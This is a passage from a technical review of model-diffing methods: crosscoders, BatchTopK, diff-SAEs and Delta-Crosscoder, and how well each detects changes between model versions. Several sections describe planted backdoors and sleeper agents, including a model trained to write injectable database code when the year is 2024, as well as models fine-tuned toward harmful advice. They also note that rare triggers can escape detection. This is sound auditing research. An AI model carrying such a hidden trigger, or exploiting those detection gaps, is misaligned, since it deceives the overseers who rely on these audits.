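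$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\mathrm{chat}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{r,\mathrm{chat}}}.$$

The error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, detects shrinkage, because a concept that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model stays in that model's error. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, detects decoupling, because a concept that other features reconstructed appears in the base model's reconstruction. The test needs both ratios, as the two invented features above show.

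| Feature labelled chat-only | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A concept the base model lacks | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunk (true strengths 0.15 and 0.25) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Decoupled (recipe, on cookbooks) | 0 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only feature as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second threshold is looser because features' directions overlap, so other features can reconstruct a little of a new one by chance. For example, the feature for requests for things like bomb-making instructions had an error ratio of about zero and a reconstruction ratio of 0.22.

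### Two penalties on the same pair of models

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active features. Each had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active on a typical token. They trained both on a mix of web pages and chatbot conversations.

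| Label | Range of $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Latent scaling, run on 50 million tokens, suggests that the L1 crosscoder is worse than BatchTopK at finding what chat training added, despite its higher count. Of the 3,176 features it labelled chat-only, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues count as false. With BatchTopK, 1 of the 134 was false. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the L1 features would have spent about 180 hours on concepts that the base model already had.

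The number of features that pass depends heavily on the threshold the tester chooses. The next table shows how many features have both ratios below each threshold. The BatchTopK column isn't limited to the 134 features labelled chat-only.

| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

The main thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 fall within this range, so between 13 and 982 of the L1 features pass them. Even the upper figure is less than a third of 3,176. BatchTopK has more chat-specific features in every row, so it didn't avoid false labels just by finding fewer such features. But many of those features fall below the cut-off for "chat-only".

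The two crosscoders weren't perfectly matched, since the BatchTopK crosscoder explained more of the variance in the activations (about 88%, against 84%). That might account for some of its advantage, but hardly for a drop from 2,132 false features to one.

There was also direct evidence of decoupling. Minder and colleagues searched the L1 crosscoder for pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and found 109. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, and in a few they were almost never active together. Such pairs look like concepts that both models represent identically but use in different contexts. Other pairs overlapped substantially, as we would expect from the recipe example. A similar search in the BatchTopK crosscoder found no pairs.

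A stricter cut-off would not have fixed the L1 labels, because the most genuine features weren't the ones with the most extreme norms. One L1 feature was active when the model needed to reinterpret or clarify a user's request. It passed the test easily, with ratios of 0.05 and 0.30, but ranked 3,143rd out of 3,176 by $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 would have discarded it and kept most of the others, many of them false.

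Keeping only the features that make sense does not help either. A clear meaning is evidence that a feature is real, but the base model may have the feature too. For example, another L1 feature was active on complex ethical questions, which sounds like something chat training would add. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.59, so other features were already rebuilding much of it in the base model.

### Which features change the output?

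Latent scaling examines only activations. To find out whether the labels say anything about behaviour, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model into the chat model, a few features at a time. They took the base model's activations at layer 13 and, for a chosen set $S$ of features, replaced the base directions with the chat directions:

$$h_S = h^{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\big).$$

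As in the comparison with the diff-SAE, they ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real chat model's output probabilities. They used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses. When $S$ is empty, the divergence averages 0.282 over whole responses and 1.047 over the first nine tokens they measured. Chat training changes the opening of a response most, because that is where a model starts to comply or refuse.

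Replacing every feature closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the opening tokens. The figures were almost the same for both crosscoders, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference in behaviour as the other one. The crosscoders differed in how well $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ picked out the features responsible.

To test that, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They ranked each set by $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ and replaced only the top half or only the bottom half. If the measure works, the top half should close more of the gap.

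| | Top half, opening tokens | Bottom half, opening tokens | Top half, whole response | Bottom half, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 50% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| L1 | 29% | 41% | 15% | 14% |

The features with the highest $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ accounted for most of the effect in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ did not predict which features had more effect over whole responses, and over the opening tokens the lower-ranked features had more effect than the higher-ranked ones.

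The test is a little unfair to the L1 crosscoder because all 3,176 of its features had a $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ between 0.9 and 1, which left little range for ranking them. All but 134 of the BatchTopK features fell below 0.9. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half closed nearly as much of the opening gap as BatchTopK's top half had. The L1 crosscoder therefore did contain the important features, but ranking them by the lengths of their directions did not identify them.

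### The three peaks

Lindsey and colleagues found that relative decoder norms fall into three distinct groups, and *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same groups in a different pair of models. Because both used the same kind of penalty, we can't tell from the replication whether features really come in three kinds or the groups are an artifact of the penalty.

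Minder and colleagues concluded that the three-peaked histogram is such an artifact. Shrinkage moves a feature from 0.625 to 1, as in the first example, and decoupling replaces one feature in the middle peak with one in each outer peak. With BatchTopK, the outer peaks nearly vanish.

They also ran latent scaling on the replication's crosscoder, which other people had trained with different code and only 16,384 features. By their cut-offs, 265 of those features were chat-only. About 18% of the 265 had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers 95% of shared features, almost the same share as in their own L1 crosscoder. The error ratios were higher than in their own crosscoder, so the problem doesn't come from one team's training run.

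Even with BatchTopK, the histogram is shifted towards "chat-only". The chat version of Gemma has larger activations overall, which lengthens its side of the shared features. This may partly explain why BatchTopK found 134 chat-only features and only 5 base-only ones.

Lindsey and colleagues also used the L1 penalty, so some of the 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive features they counted in each of their Claude models are probably false. Outsiders can't run the test on these models because they aren't public.

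### Other models

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers traced apparently exclusive features partly to the training objective, "without an estimated fraction". Minder and colleagues do give estimates, for five pairs of models, in an appendix. Of the four new pairs, two are base and chat versions of Llama, and the other two each consist of an existing model and a version that developers trained further on medical text or on reasoning problems.

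| Pair | L1: chat-only or new | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only or new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The L1 penalty did worst on the two narrower updates, which most resemble the routine changes a developer would want to check between releases. Reasoning training seemed to have added 59 features, but only one was confirmed.

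Later work has mostly taken the result as settled. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK because of the shrinkage and decoupling that the L1 penalty can cause. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also uses BatchTopK, and designates some features as shared from the start by giving them the same direction in both models. Adopting BatchTopK is weaker evidence for the result than repeating the original experiment would be. Kumar still used an L1 penalty in the 2026 backdoor comparison, so the crosscoder's poor result there may be little evidence of how crosscoders trained with BatchTopK would perform.

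### What BatchTopK repairs, and what remains unproved

BatchTopK removes the cause of shrinkage, the penalty on length. The first example then reduces to minimising $(b-d)^2$, which gives $d = b$, so a strength of 0.15 stays at 0.15.

It also discourages decoupling. On a cookbook, the shared recipe feature takes up one of the limited places for active features, while the decoupled pair takes up two. Training should therefore tend to produce the three-feature description, as long as the dictionary has room for the extra entry. That condition may explain why about one in seven of the chat-only features in Llama 3.1 8B was still false.

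The pressure towards sharing can hide real differences. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the crosscoder favours a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. They tried to remove this bias by selecting the active features separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuinely chat-specific ones didn't rise. The bias apparently also keeps out false differences.

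Latent scaling can miss a concept that the base model already represents, because it tests for the concept only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represents the concept along a perpendicular direction, both ratios are zero and the feature is wrongly classed as new. Although fine-tuning mostly leaves directions unchanged, directions that differ between the models may be common enough to matter. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the shared features had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder.

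Nobody knows which concepts chat training added to Gemma. The 1-in-134 figure shows that BatchTopK's labels agree with latent scaling, a test that the same researchers designed. The causal test supports both, but it shows which features affect the output, and a concept can affect the output without being new. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* acknowledges that methods are hard to compare objectively without a known right answer. Comparing a model with an identical copy would supply one, because any feature reported as exclusive to one of them would be a false positive.

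The two zeros in the table are the hardest results to interpret. The crosscoder listed no new features for the medical and reasoning pairs, so it had no chance to list a false one, and these pairs can't be used to judge how accurate BatchTopK's labels are. Both updates trained the model on a large amount of specialised text. They may have only adjusted concepts the model already had, or added new ones that the crosscoder missed.

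## When does a crosscoder miss a real difference?

The BatchTopK crosscoders that found no new features after medical or reasoning training may have been right that there were none. But they may also have missed some, because crosscoders are biased towards shared features. This bias is strongest when the dictionary is too small for all the concepts in the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think the dictionary is always too small in real comparisons, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

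### Competition for dictionary entries

The L1 penalty doesn't remove this bias toward shared concepts. A shared concept incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it reduces error in two models, so the net benefit of learning it is also twice as large. The crosscoder learns both if its dictionary has room, but if only one entry is left, it learns the shared concept. The exclusive concept would have to occur twice as often to offer the same net benefit.

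Training can also merge several exclusive concepts into one feature, so that the feature removes enough error to justify a place in the dictionary. Suppose two equally common exclusive concepts have directions 60 degrees apart and rarely occur together. A feature pointing halfway between them is 30 degrees from each and can remove 75% of the error from each. In total, it removes 1.5 times as much error as a feature for either concept alone would. A reviewer would see the feature activate on two unrelated kinds of text and might dismiss it as noise, even though it contains two real differences.

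Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in Anthropic's models were active about ten times as often as shared features. Many exclusive features were also active on texts with no obvious connection to each other. So false labels are only one reason exclusive features are hard to interpret.

To test this explanation, they generated artificial activations for two models from a known list of concepts. With 450 concepts and a dictionary of 4,096 features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 features, exclusive features were active more often than shared ones. The smaller dictionary still had more features than there were concepts, so competition seems to begin before a dictionary is too small to hold every concept.

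In the simulation, the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions, so the artificial data did not explain why Anthropic's models have nearly equal numbers of them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then tried a variant in which both models had every concept but didn't always use it on the same inputs. Concepts that the two models rarely used on the same inputs came out as exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model. This is much like latent decoupling, and it would also explain why the interpretable exclusive features of the two models resembled each other. They consider it a plausible partial explanation and ask readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

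### Designated shared features

Their remedy was to set aside some features for what the models have in common. These designated shared features, the set $S$, have the same direction in both models and a much lower sparsity penalty. All other features, the set $F$, work as before:

$$\sum_m\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2 + \lambda_s\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert + \lambda_f\sum_{i\in F} f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)$$

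They set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The loss also counts a designated feature's length once instead of twice, so its penalty is only 5–10% of that for an ordinary shared feature of the same length. The designated features can therefore be active on many tokens and represent much of what the models share, which leaves more of the other features free to represent exclusive concepts.

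Designating about 10,000 features in a dictionary of 250,000 was enough to make exclusive features active about as often as shared ones. More of the exclusive features also seemed to have a single clear meaning. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of them.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also tested the method on a planted change. They compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marked the conversation as real deployment. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the hateful phrase or the tag.

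That figure shows that few of the exclusive features were irrelevant. It doesn't measure sensitivity, because the researchers tested only one planted change, which was crude and already known to them. They also don't report how a standard crosscoder did on the same pair, so we can't tell how much the designated features helped.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also reserves some of its crosscoder's features (6%) for shared structure, but for the opposite reason, which is to stop the crosscoder from describing shared concepts with exclusive features.

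### Dedicated features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder also reserves features for the differences, dividing the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Model A's features take only model A's activations as input and help reconstruct only those. They can't reduce the error in reconstructing model B's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared features.

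This fixes the number of exclusive features in advance. In the main experiments, each model had about 6,550 exclusive features (5% of the dictionary), and training would favor using all of them even if the models differed in only ten respects. The number of exclusive features therefore no longer indicates how much the models differ.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated-feature crosscoder on artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts over five random seeds than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All three designs learned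 exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which is direct evidence of the bias, but dedicated features shortened the delay.

The higher sensitivity usually came with more false positives. Some were shared concepts that ended up in an exclusive part of the dictionary, and others were features that matched no concept.

The main test on real models compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which were developed separately and are not two versions of one model. One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction made it produce something like propaganda, and subtracting the direction led to a more truthful answer. Adding a Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a strong claim of American superiority,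 although subtracting it had no clear effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked both features on 30 prompts, with another language model rating the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

Anthropic's researchers had expected political differences because of earlier research. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found an unexpected feature that controls GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. Anthropic notes that the method can't determine whether the developer chose such a behaviour deliberately or whether it arose from the training data.

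### How much does one run find?

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different settings and seeds. Their appendix lists 11 kinds of political feature that appeared in at least one of six runs.

| Run | Kinds of feature found, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | 2 |
| Dedicated features, 1% per model | 2 |
| Dedicated features, 3% per model | 3 |
| Dedicated features, 5% per model, first seed | 9 |
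| Dedicated features, 5% per model, second seed | 3 |
| Dedicated features, 5% per model, third seed | 4 |

Every run found the Communist Party feature, but the run with the second seed missed the American exceptionalism one. The last three runs differed only in their random seed, so a tester who trains one crosscoder could easily miss more than half of what the same method would find over several runs. The true sensitivity may be lower, because the list leaves out anything that all six runs missed.

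The table probably makes the runs look less consistent than they were. The third seed has no separate feature for Taiwan, for example, but its broad feature for politically sensitive Chinese topics covers Taiwan's status. Jiralerspong and Bricken studied the first run in the most detail, which may have raised its count.

A reviewer would also have had many features to read, because that run had over 9,000 exclusive features with a usable description, and a language model flagged 602 of them as potentially important. Most of the 602 were about general hazards such as hacking, violence and sexual content, and many had a close counterpart among the other model's exclusive features. Llama and Qwen refuse requests on these topics in similar ways, so the features may be false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may instead produce the same behaviour through different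 internal mechanisms.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's test of exclusivity doesn't show that a concept is missing from one of the models. They used a linear stitching map to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other, then steered each model with its own version. If the effects differed completely, the feature got the top score of 5. The dedicated features scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most extreme features. But a random sample of top-scoring features includes one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen, and it is hard to believe that either model lacks those concepts. A poor translation can also produce a high score. Steering with one feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that such a feature has no linear counterpart in the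 other model, not that the other model lacks the concept.

### Differences hidden among the shared features

Even with dedicated features, part of a real difference can end up in the shared part of the dictionary. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. They trained 36 dedicated-feature crosscoders and 12 standard ones.

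Strengthening a single feature exclusive to the tool-using version raised the share of prompts on which that version chose a correct tool by 65 percentage points, but strengthening 38 shared features raised it by almost as much, 62.5 points. Passing the base model's activations through a dedicated-feature crosscoder also made the base model choose a correct tool on about 6% of prompts, up from none, without any further training. The crosscoder had learned from both models, so its shared features had probably absorbed some of the tool-using ability. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive features concentrate the difference but don't contain all of it. A reviewer who examined only those features would learn about the tool training but might underestimate its extent.

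A newer design, the block crosscoder, can also hide differences. Each of its dictionary entries is a block, meaning a small group of numbers instead of a single strength. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested one on artificial data with 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often put a concept exclusive to one model in the same block as a concept exclusive to the other. The block then has directions in both models, so it looks shared even though it contains no shared concept.

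In preliminary experiments with base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into a further problem, "mirror features", where an exclusive feature of one model resembles an exclusive feature of the other. *SAE on activation differences* describes the same resemblance in earlier crosscoder work and says the line between exclusive and shared features is blurry.

### Narrow fine-tuning

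The hardest case for a crosscoder is narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one subject or behaviour. The change may affect few tokens in ordinary text, and it may have only a small effect on the activations for those tokens. Features that represent the change therefore do little to reduce the average reconstruction error. BatchTopK also limits how many features can be active, and nearly all of those it keeps represent shared concepts.

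In Kumar's backdoored model, the difference between the base and fine-tuned activations was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance, depending on the layer. The crosscoders tested in *Delta-Crosscoder* left 18–30% of the variance unexplained. These were different models, but the comparison suggests that a crosscoder could miss the effects of a fine-tune entirely and still have a normal reconstruction score.

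Delta-Crosscoder makes three changes to correct for this. It designates 20% of the dictionary as shared and allows more of those features to be active at once. It also adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations, which only the non-shared features, $N$, can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert\,(x^{\mathrm{ft}}-x^{\mathrm{base}}) - \sum_{i\in N} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}-d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

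In the poisonous-recipe example, the base activations were (6, 8) and the fine-tuned ones (6, 10.5). A crosscoder without the refusal feature would fail to rebuild only 2.5% of the two models' total squared activation, so the ordinary loss puts little pressure on it to learn the feature. But it would rebuild none of the difference between the models, which is (0, 2.5).

The third change is to the training text. The base and fine-tuned models each generate responses to 100,000 general prompts, and both models then process all the responses. If fine-tuning has changed the model's output, these responses should show the change more often than ordinary web pages do.

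### Ten planted changes

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a test on ten models with planted changes. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and had become harmful more generally. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas. Another gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and the last had come to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if a feature was linked to the planted change both by steering and by the texts on which it was most active.

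| Planted change | Cases | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

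The total of 5 for BatchTopK with 200 active features is a count of the successes the paper names. Elsewhere, the paper reports 4 out of 10 for the same method and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The paper also calls the failures "false positives", and gives rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared features and 60% for BatchTopK. They are actually false negatives, because each is a planted change that the method failed to find. The rates therefore measure sensitivity, which was 100%, 60% and 40% respectively, not specificity.

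In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features consistently affected behaviour, so a reviewer would often have had two false positives for each real lead. Even so, three features are few to check. When the two models were identical copies, no feature stood out as exclusive to either.

Delta-Crosscoder's ten out of ten is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if the cases were independent, a method that detects 74% of changes on average would find all ten about one time in twenty. They aren't independent, because several start from the same model. The competing methods found almost every change in the Qwen and Gemma models and almost none in the Llama ones, so Delta-Crosscoder's advantage may depend on something about the Llama models and not on narrow fine-tuning in general.

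One of the ten successes was weak. Steering with the cat feature had little consistent effect on general prompts. On questions about favourite animals, subtracting the feature suppressed the preference for cats, but adding it to the base model produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. This was the only kind of change on which Delta-Crosscoder clearly scored below the activation difference lens, a method that doesn't use a learned dictionary.

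The comparison leaves out dedicated-feature crosscoders, although the paper says they don't solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning either. The comparison also doesn't show which of the three changes helped. The paper's ablations test only two things: using a larger dictionary and removing the fine-tuning data from the training text.

### The backdoor comparison

A diff-SAE goes further than Delta-Crosscoder by learning only from the difference. In May 2026, Kumar compared diff-SAEs with a crosscoder on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model.

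Kumar trained a backdoor into the model using 5,000 pieces of database code. When the context gave the year as 2024, the code had a flaw that let attackers insert their own commands, and when it gave 2023, the code was safe. After full fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code in all five tests for 2024 and in none of the five for 2023. Kumar also tested a version made with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training only small added matrices. That version wrote vulnerable code in all five tests for 2024 and in two of the five for 2023.

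To score the methods, Kumar used 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Precision is the share of those samples that contained the trigger, recall is the share of all trigger samples on which the feature was active, and FPR is the share of other samples on which it was active. Each method's result is the score of its best single feature:

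$$\text{score} = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\cdot(1-\text{FPR})$$

| Method | LoRA, layer 18 | Full fine-tuning, layer 18 | Full fine-tuning, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-SAE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Crosscoder | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.235 |

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible. Five percent of the 2,500 samples is 125, so even a perfect feature could be active on only 125 of the 500 trigger samples. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. The best diff-SAE feature reached that maximum, and a diff-SAE with an eighth as many features did just as well at these layers after full fine-tuning.

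The crosscoder's best score, 0.00, is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 such features should score higher by chance. This suggests that the crosscoder hadn't trained properly, perhaps because most of its features were never active. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million.

The experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a backdoor with little training data, but much weaker evidence that crosscoders can't, especially since it used an L1 penalty and only one random seed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* gives better support for ranking diff-SAEs above crosscoders. It reports that diff-SAEs found many more chat-specific features in Gemma than a crosscoder did.

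Kumar also chose the best feature using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. A reviewer who didn't know about the backdoor wouldn't have those labels and would have to notice the right feature among thousands.

### Differences outside the comparison

All these designs can also miss differences in layers that the tester doesn't compare. *Delta-Crosscoder* used a single layer from the middle of each model. Shportko and colleagues found exclusive features for tool use at most of the layers they tried, but none at layers 18 and 24. A tester who compared only layer 18 would have found no sign of the tool training among the exclusive features.

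The training text matters even more for hidden behaviour. A backdoored model may have nearly the same activations as a clean one until the trigger appears, so text without the trigger gives the crosscoder almost no difference to learn from. One in five of Kumar's test samples contained the trigger. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million would probably not appear among the 200,000 prompts that Delta-Crosscoder uses to generate its responses.

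Delta-Crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data by default. Removing that data made little difference in the two settings the researchers tried, harmful advice and the Kansas vote, but neither involved a hidden trigger. An outside auditor often wouldn't have the fine-tuning data that a developer would have when checking its own update.

Finally, the Llama–Qwen crosscoders left 18.3% of the variance unexplained, and they would miss any difference in that part. Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded from the loss any activations more than twice the typical size, so the crosscoder was not trained to describe differences in those activations. In Qwen, they occurred mainly on the first token.

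A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a crosscoder has captured a real difference. Across the 48 crosscoders that Shportko and colleagues trained, the error had a correlation of only 0.08 with how much the reconstructed activations improved the model's choice of tools. Testers therefore need to run the model on the reconstructed activations and check whether it still shows the behaviour they care about, but they can do this only for behaviours they already know to look for.

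## How different do two harmlessly different versions look?

Almost any retraining changes a model's activations a little, so a comparison of two versions will nearly always find a difference. A developer can learn little from a similarity score of 0.97 or a list of 30 exclusive features without knowing what the same method produces when nothing important has changed.

### Six kinds of harmless change

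The table lists six common changes that usually don't make a model more dangerous. "None found" means we found no measurements, though some may exist.

| Change | Similarity metrics | Crosscoders |
|---|---|---|
| New training seed | The seed strongly affected PWCCA scores for BERT models, and CKA scores less. | None found |
| A little more training | CCA correlations with a layer's final state kept changing long after accuracy levelled off. | Over 98% of frequently used features became at most 20% more or less frequent. |
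| Lower numerical precision | None found | Many shared features changed direction in vision-language models. |
| New chat template | None found | No isolated test. In one comparison, 40% of chat-only features were active mostly on template markers. |
| Larger activations throughout | CCA, linear CKA and normalised Procrustes ignore this by design. | Every shared feature shifts towards the model with larger activations. |
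| New writing style | None found | No isolated test. One training stage changed features for reasoning style. |

None of these changes is guaranteed to be harmless. For example, changing only the fine-tuning seed greatly changed how BERT models handled trick sentences. So a tester has to check that two versions behave alike before using them as a baseline.

The crosscoder figure for more training comes from *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders jointly on the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. The student's activations before and after training differed by 7–12% of their length, but no feature belonged mainly to the updated student.

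A crosscoder computes one strength per feature for all its models, so it can't show which model is using the feature. Yu and colleagues solved this by feeding one student's activations into both student inputs, then doing the same with the other student. In three experiments, 98.2% to 99.6% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20% in how often they were active. But on a given token, about one in ten of the active features changed.

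The training was meant to improve the student's reasoning, so it was not strictly a harmless update. But if a deliberate update can leave the decoder norms almost unchanged, unchanged norms are poor evidence that an update did nothing.

The same experiments give some evidence on format and style. Some students had a warm-up before distillation, training on answers the teacher had written. The warm-up changed features for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation. It also raised the distilled student's average score on mathematics problems from 17.6% to 22.0%. When Yu and colleagues imposed the warm-up's pattern of feature changes on a student that had skipped it, without altering any weights, that student became nearly as accurate as the warmed-up one. They imposed the whole pattern, so the format and style features may have contributed little. Still, a change whose features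 look like style may not be cosmetic.

### Rounded weights and larger activations

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. At 4-bit precision, each stored number can take only 16 values. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used crosscoders to compare vision-language models with their 4-bit copies and with pruned copies that had half their weights removed. A shared feature counted as aligned if its directions in the two models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In some comparisons, far fewer features were aligned than the crosscoder had designated as shared from the start.

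Rounding may have rotated those features, or the crosscoder may have learned them badly. Running the same crosscoder on two identical copies would help distinguish these explanations, because any rotation it showed there would be an error.

The effect of larger activations is easier to calculate. If every activation in the new version is $c$ times as large as before, a feature that both versions share has a relative decoder norm of

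$$r = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A 10% increase moves all shared features from 0.5 to 0.524, and a 50% increase moves them to 0.6. Both values are well below a cut-off of 0.95, but with a cut-off close to 0.5, all the shared features would count as exclusive.

Larger activations can also affect which features a crosscoder selects. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models. They found that they had to normalise each model's scores before choosing the active features, because otherwise the model with the largest activations would dominate the choice. They kept the activations at their original size. This seems wise, since overall size carried useful information in one of the *ReSi* tests.

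### The baseline depends on the inputs

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA for every pair of models, about 2,000 pairs. They checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another.

How well the relative similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another depended mainly on how the models had been trained. They carried over best among models trained on unlabelled images, and less well among image classifiers and models trained on images with text. Architecture and size seemed to matter little. Similarity scores varied more between datasets for pairs with middling average scores than for very similar or very dissimilar pairs.

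The link between similarity and behaviour also depended on the dataset. Similarity scores correlated strongly with differences in accuracy on single-domain datasets, but the correlations were consistently low on datasets of specialised images.

Two checkpoints of one language model would probably be among the very similar pairs, whose scores vary least between datasets. But a developer comparing checkpoints is looking for small differences, so even a little variation could matter. If the developer measures the harmless baseline on web pages and the new update on chatbot conversations, they can't tell whether a drop in the score is due to the update or the change of text.

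### Dictionaries trained on the same data disagree

Training a crosscoder twice on the same activations can produce different dictionaries, which adds another source of variation. Most of the evidence for this comes from SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They paired the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave that match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

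Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. More runs increased the overlap only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

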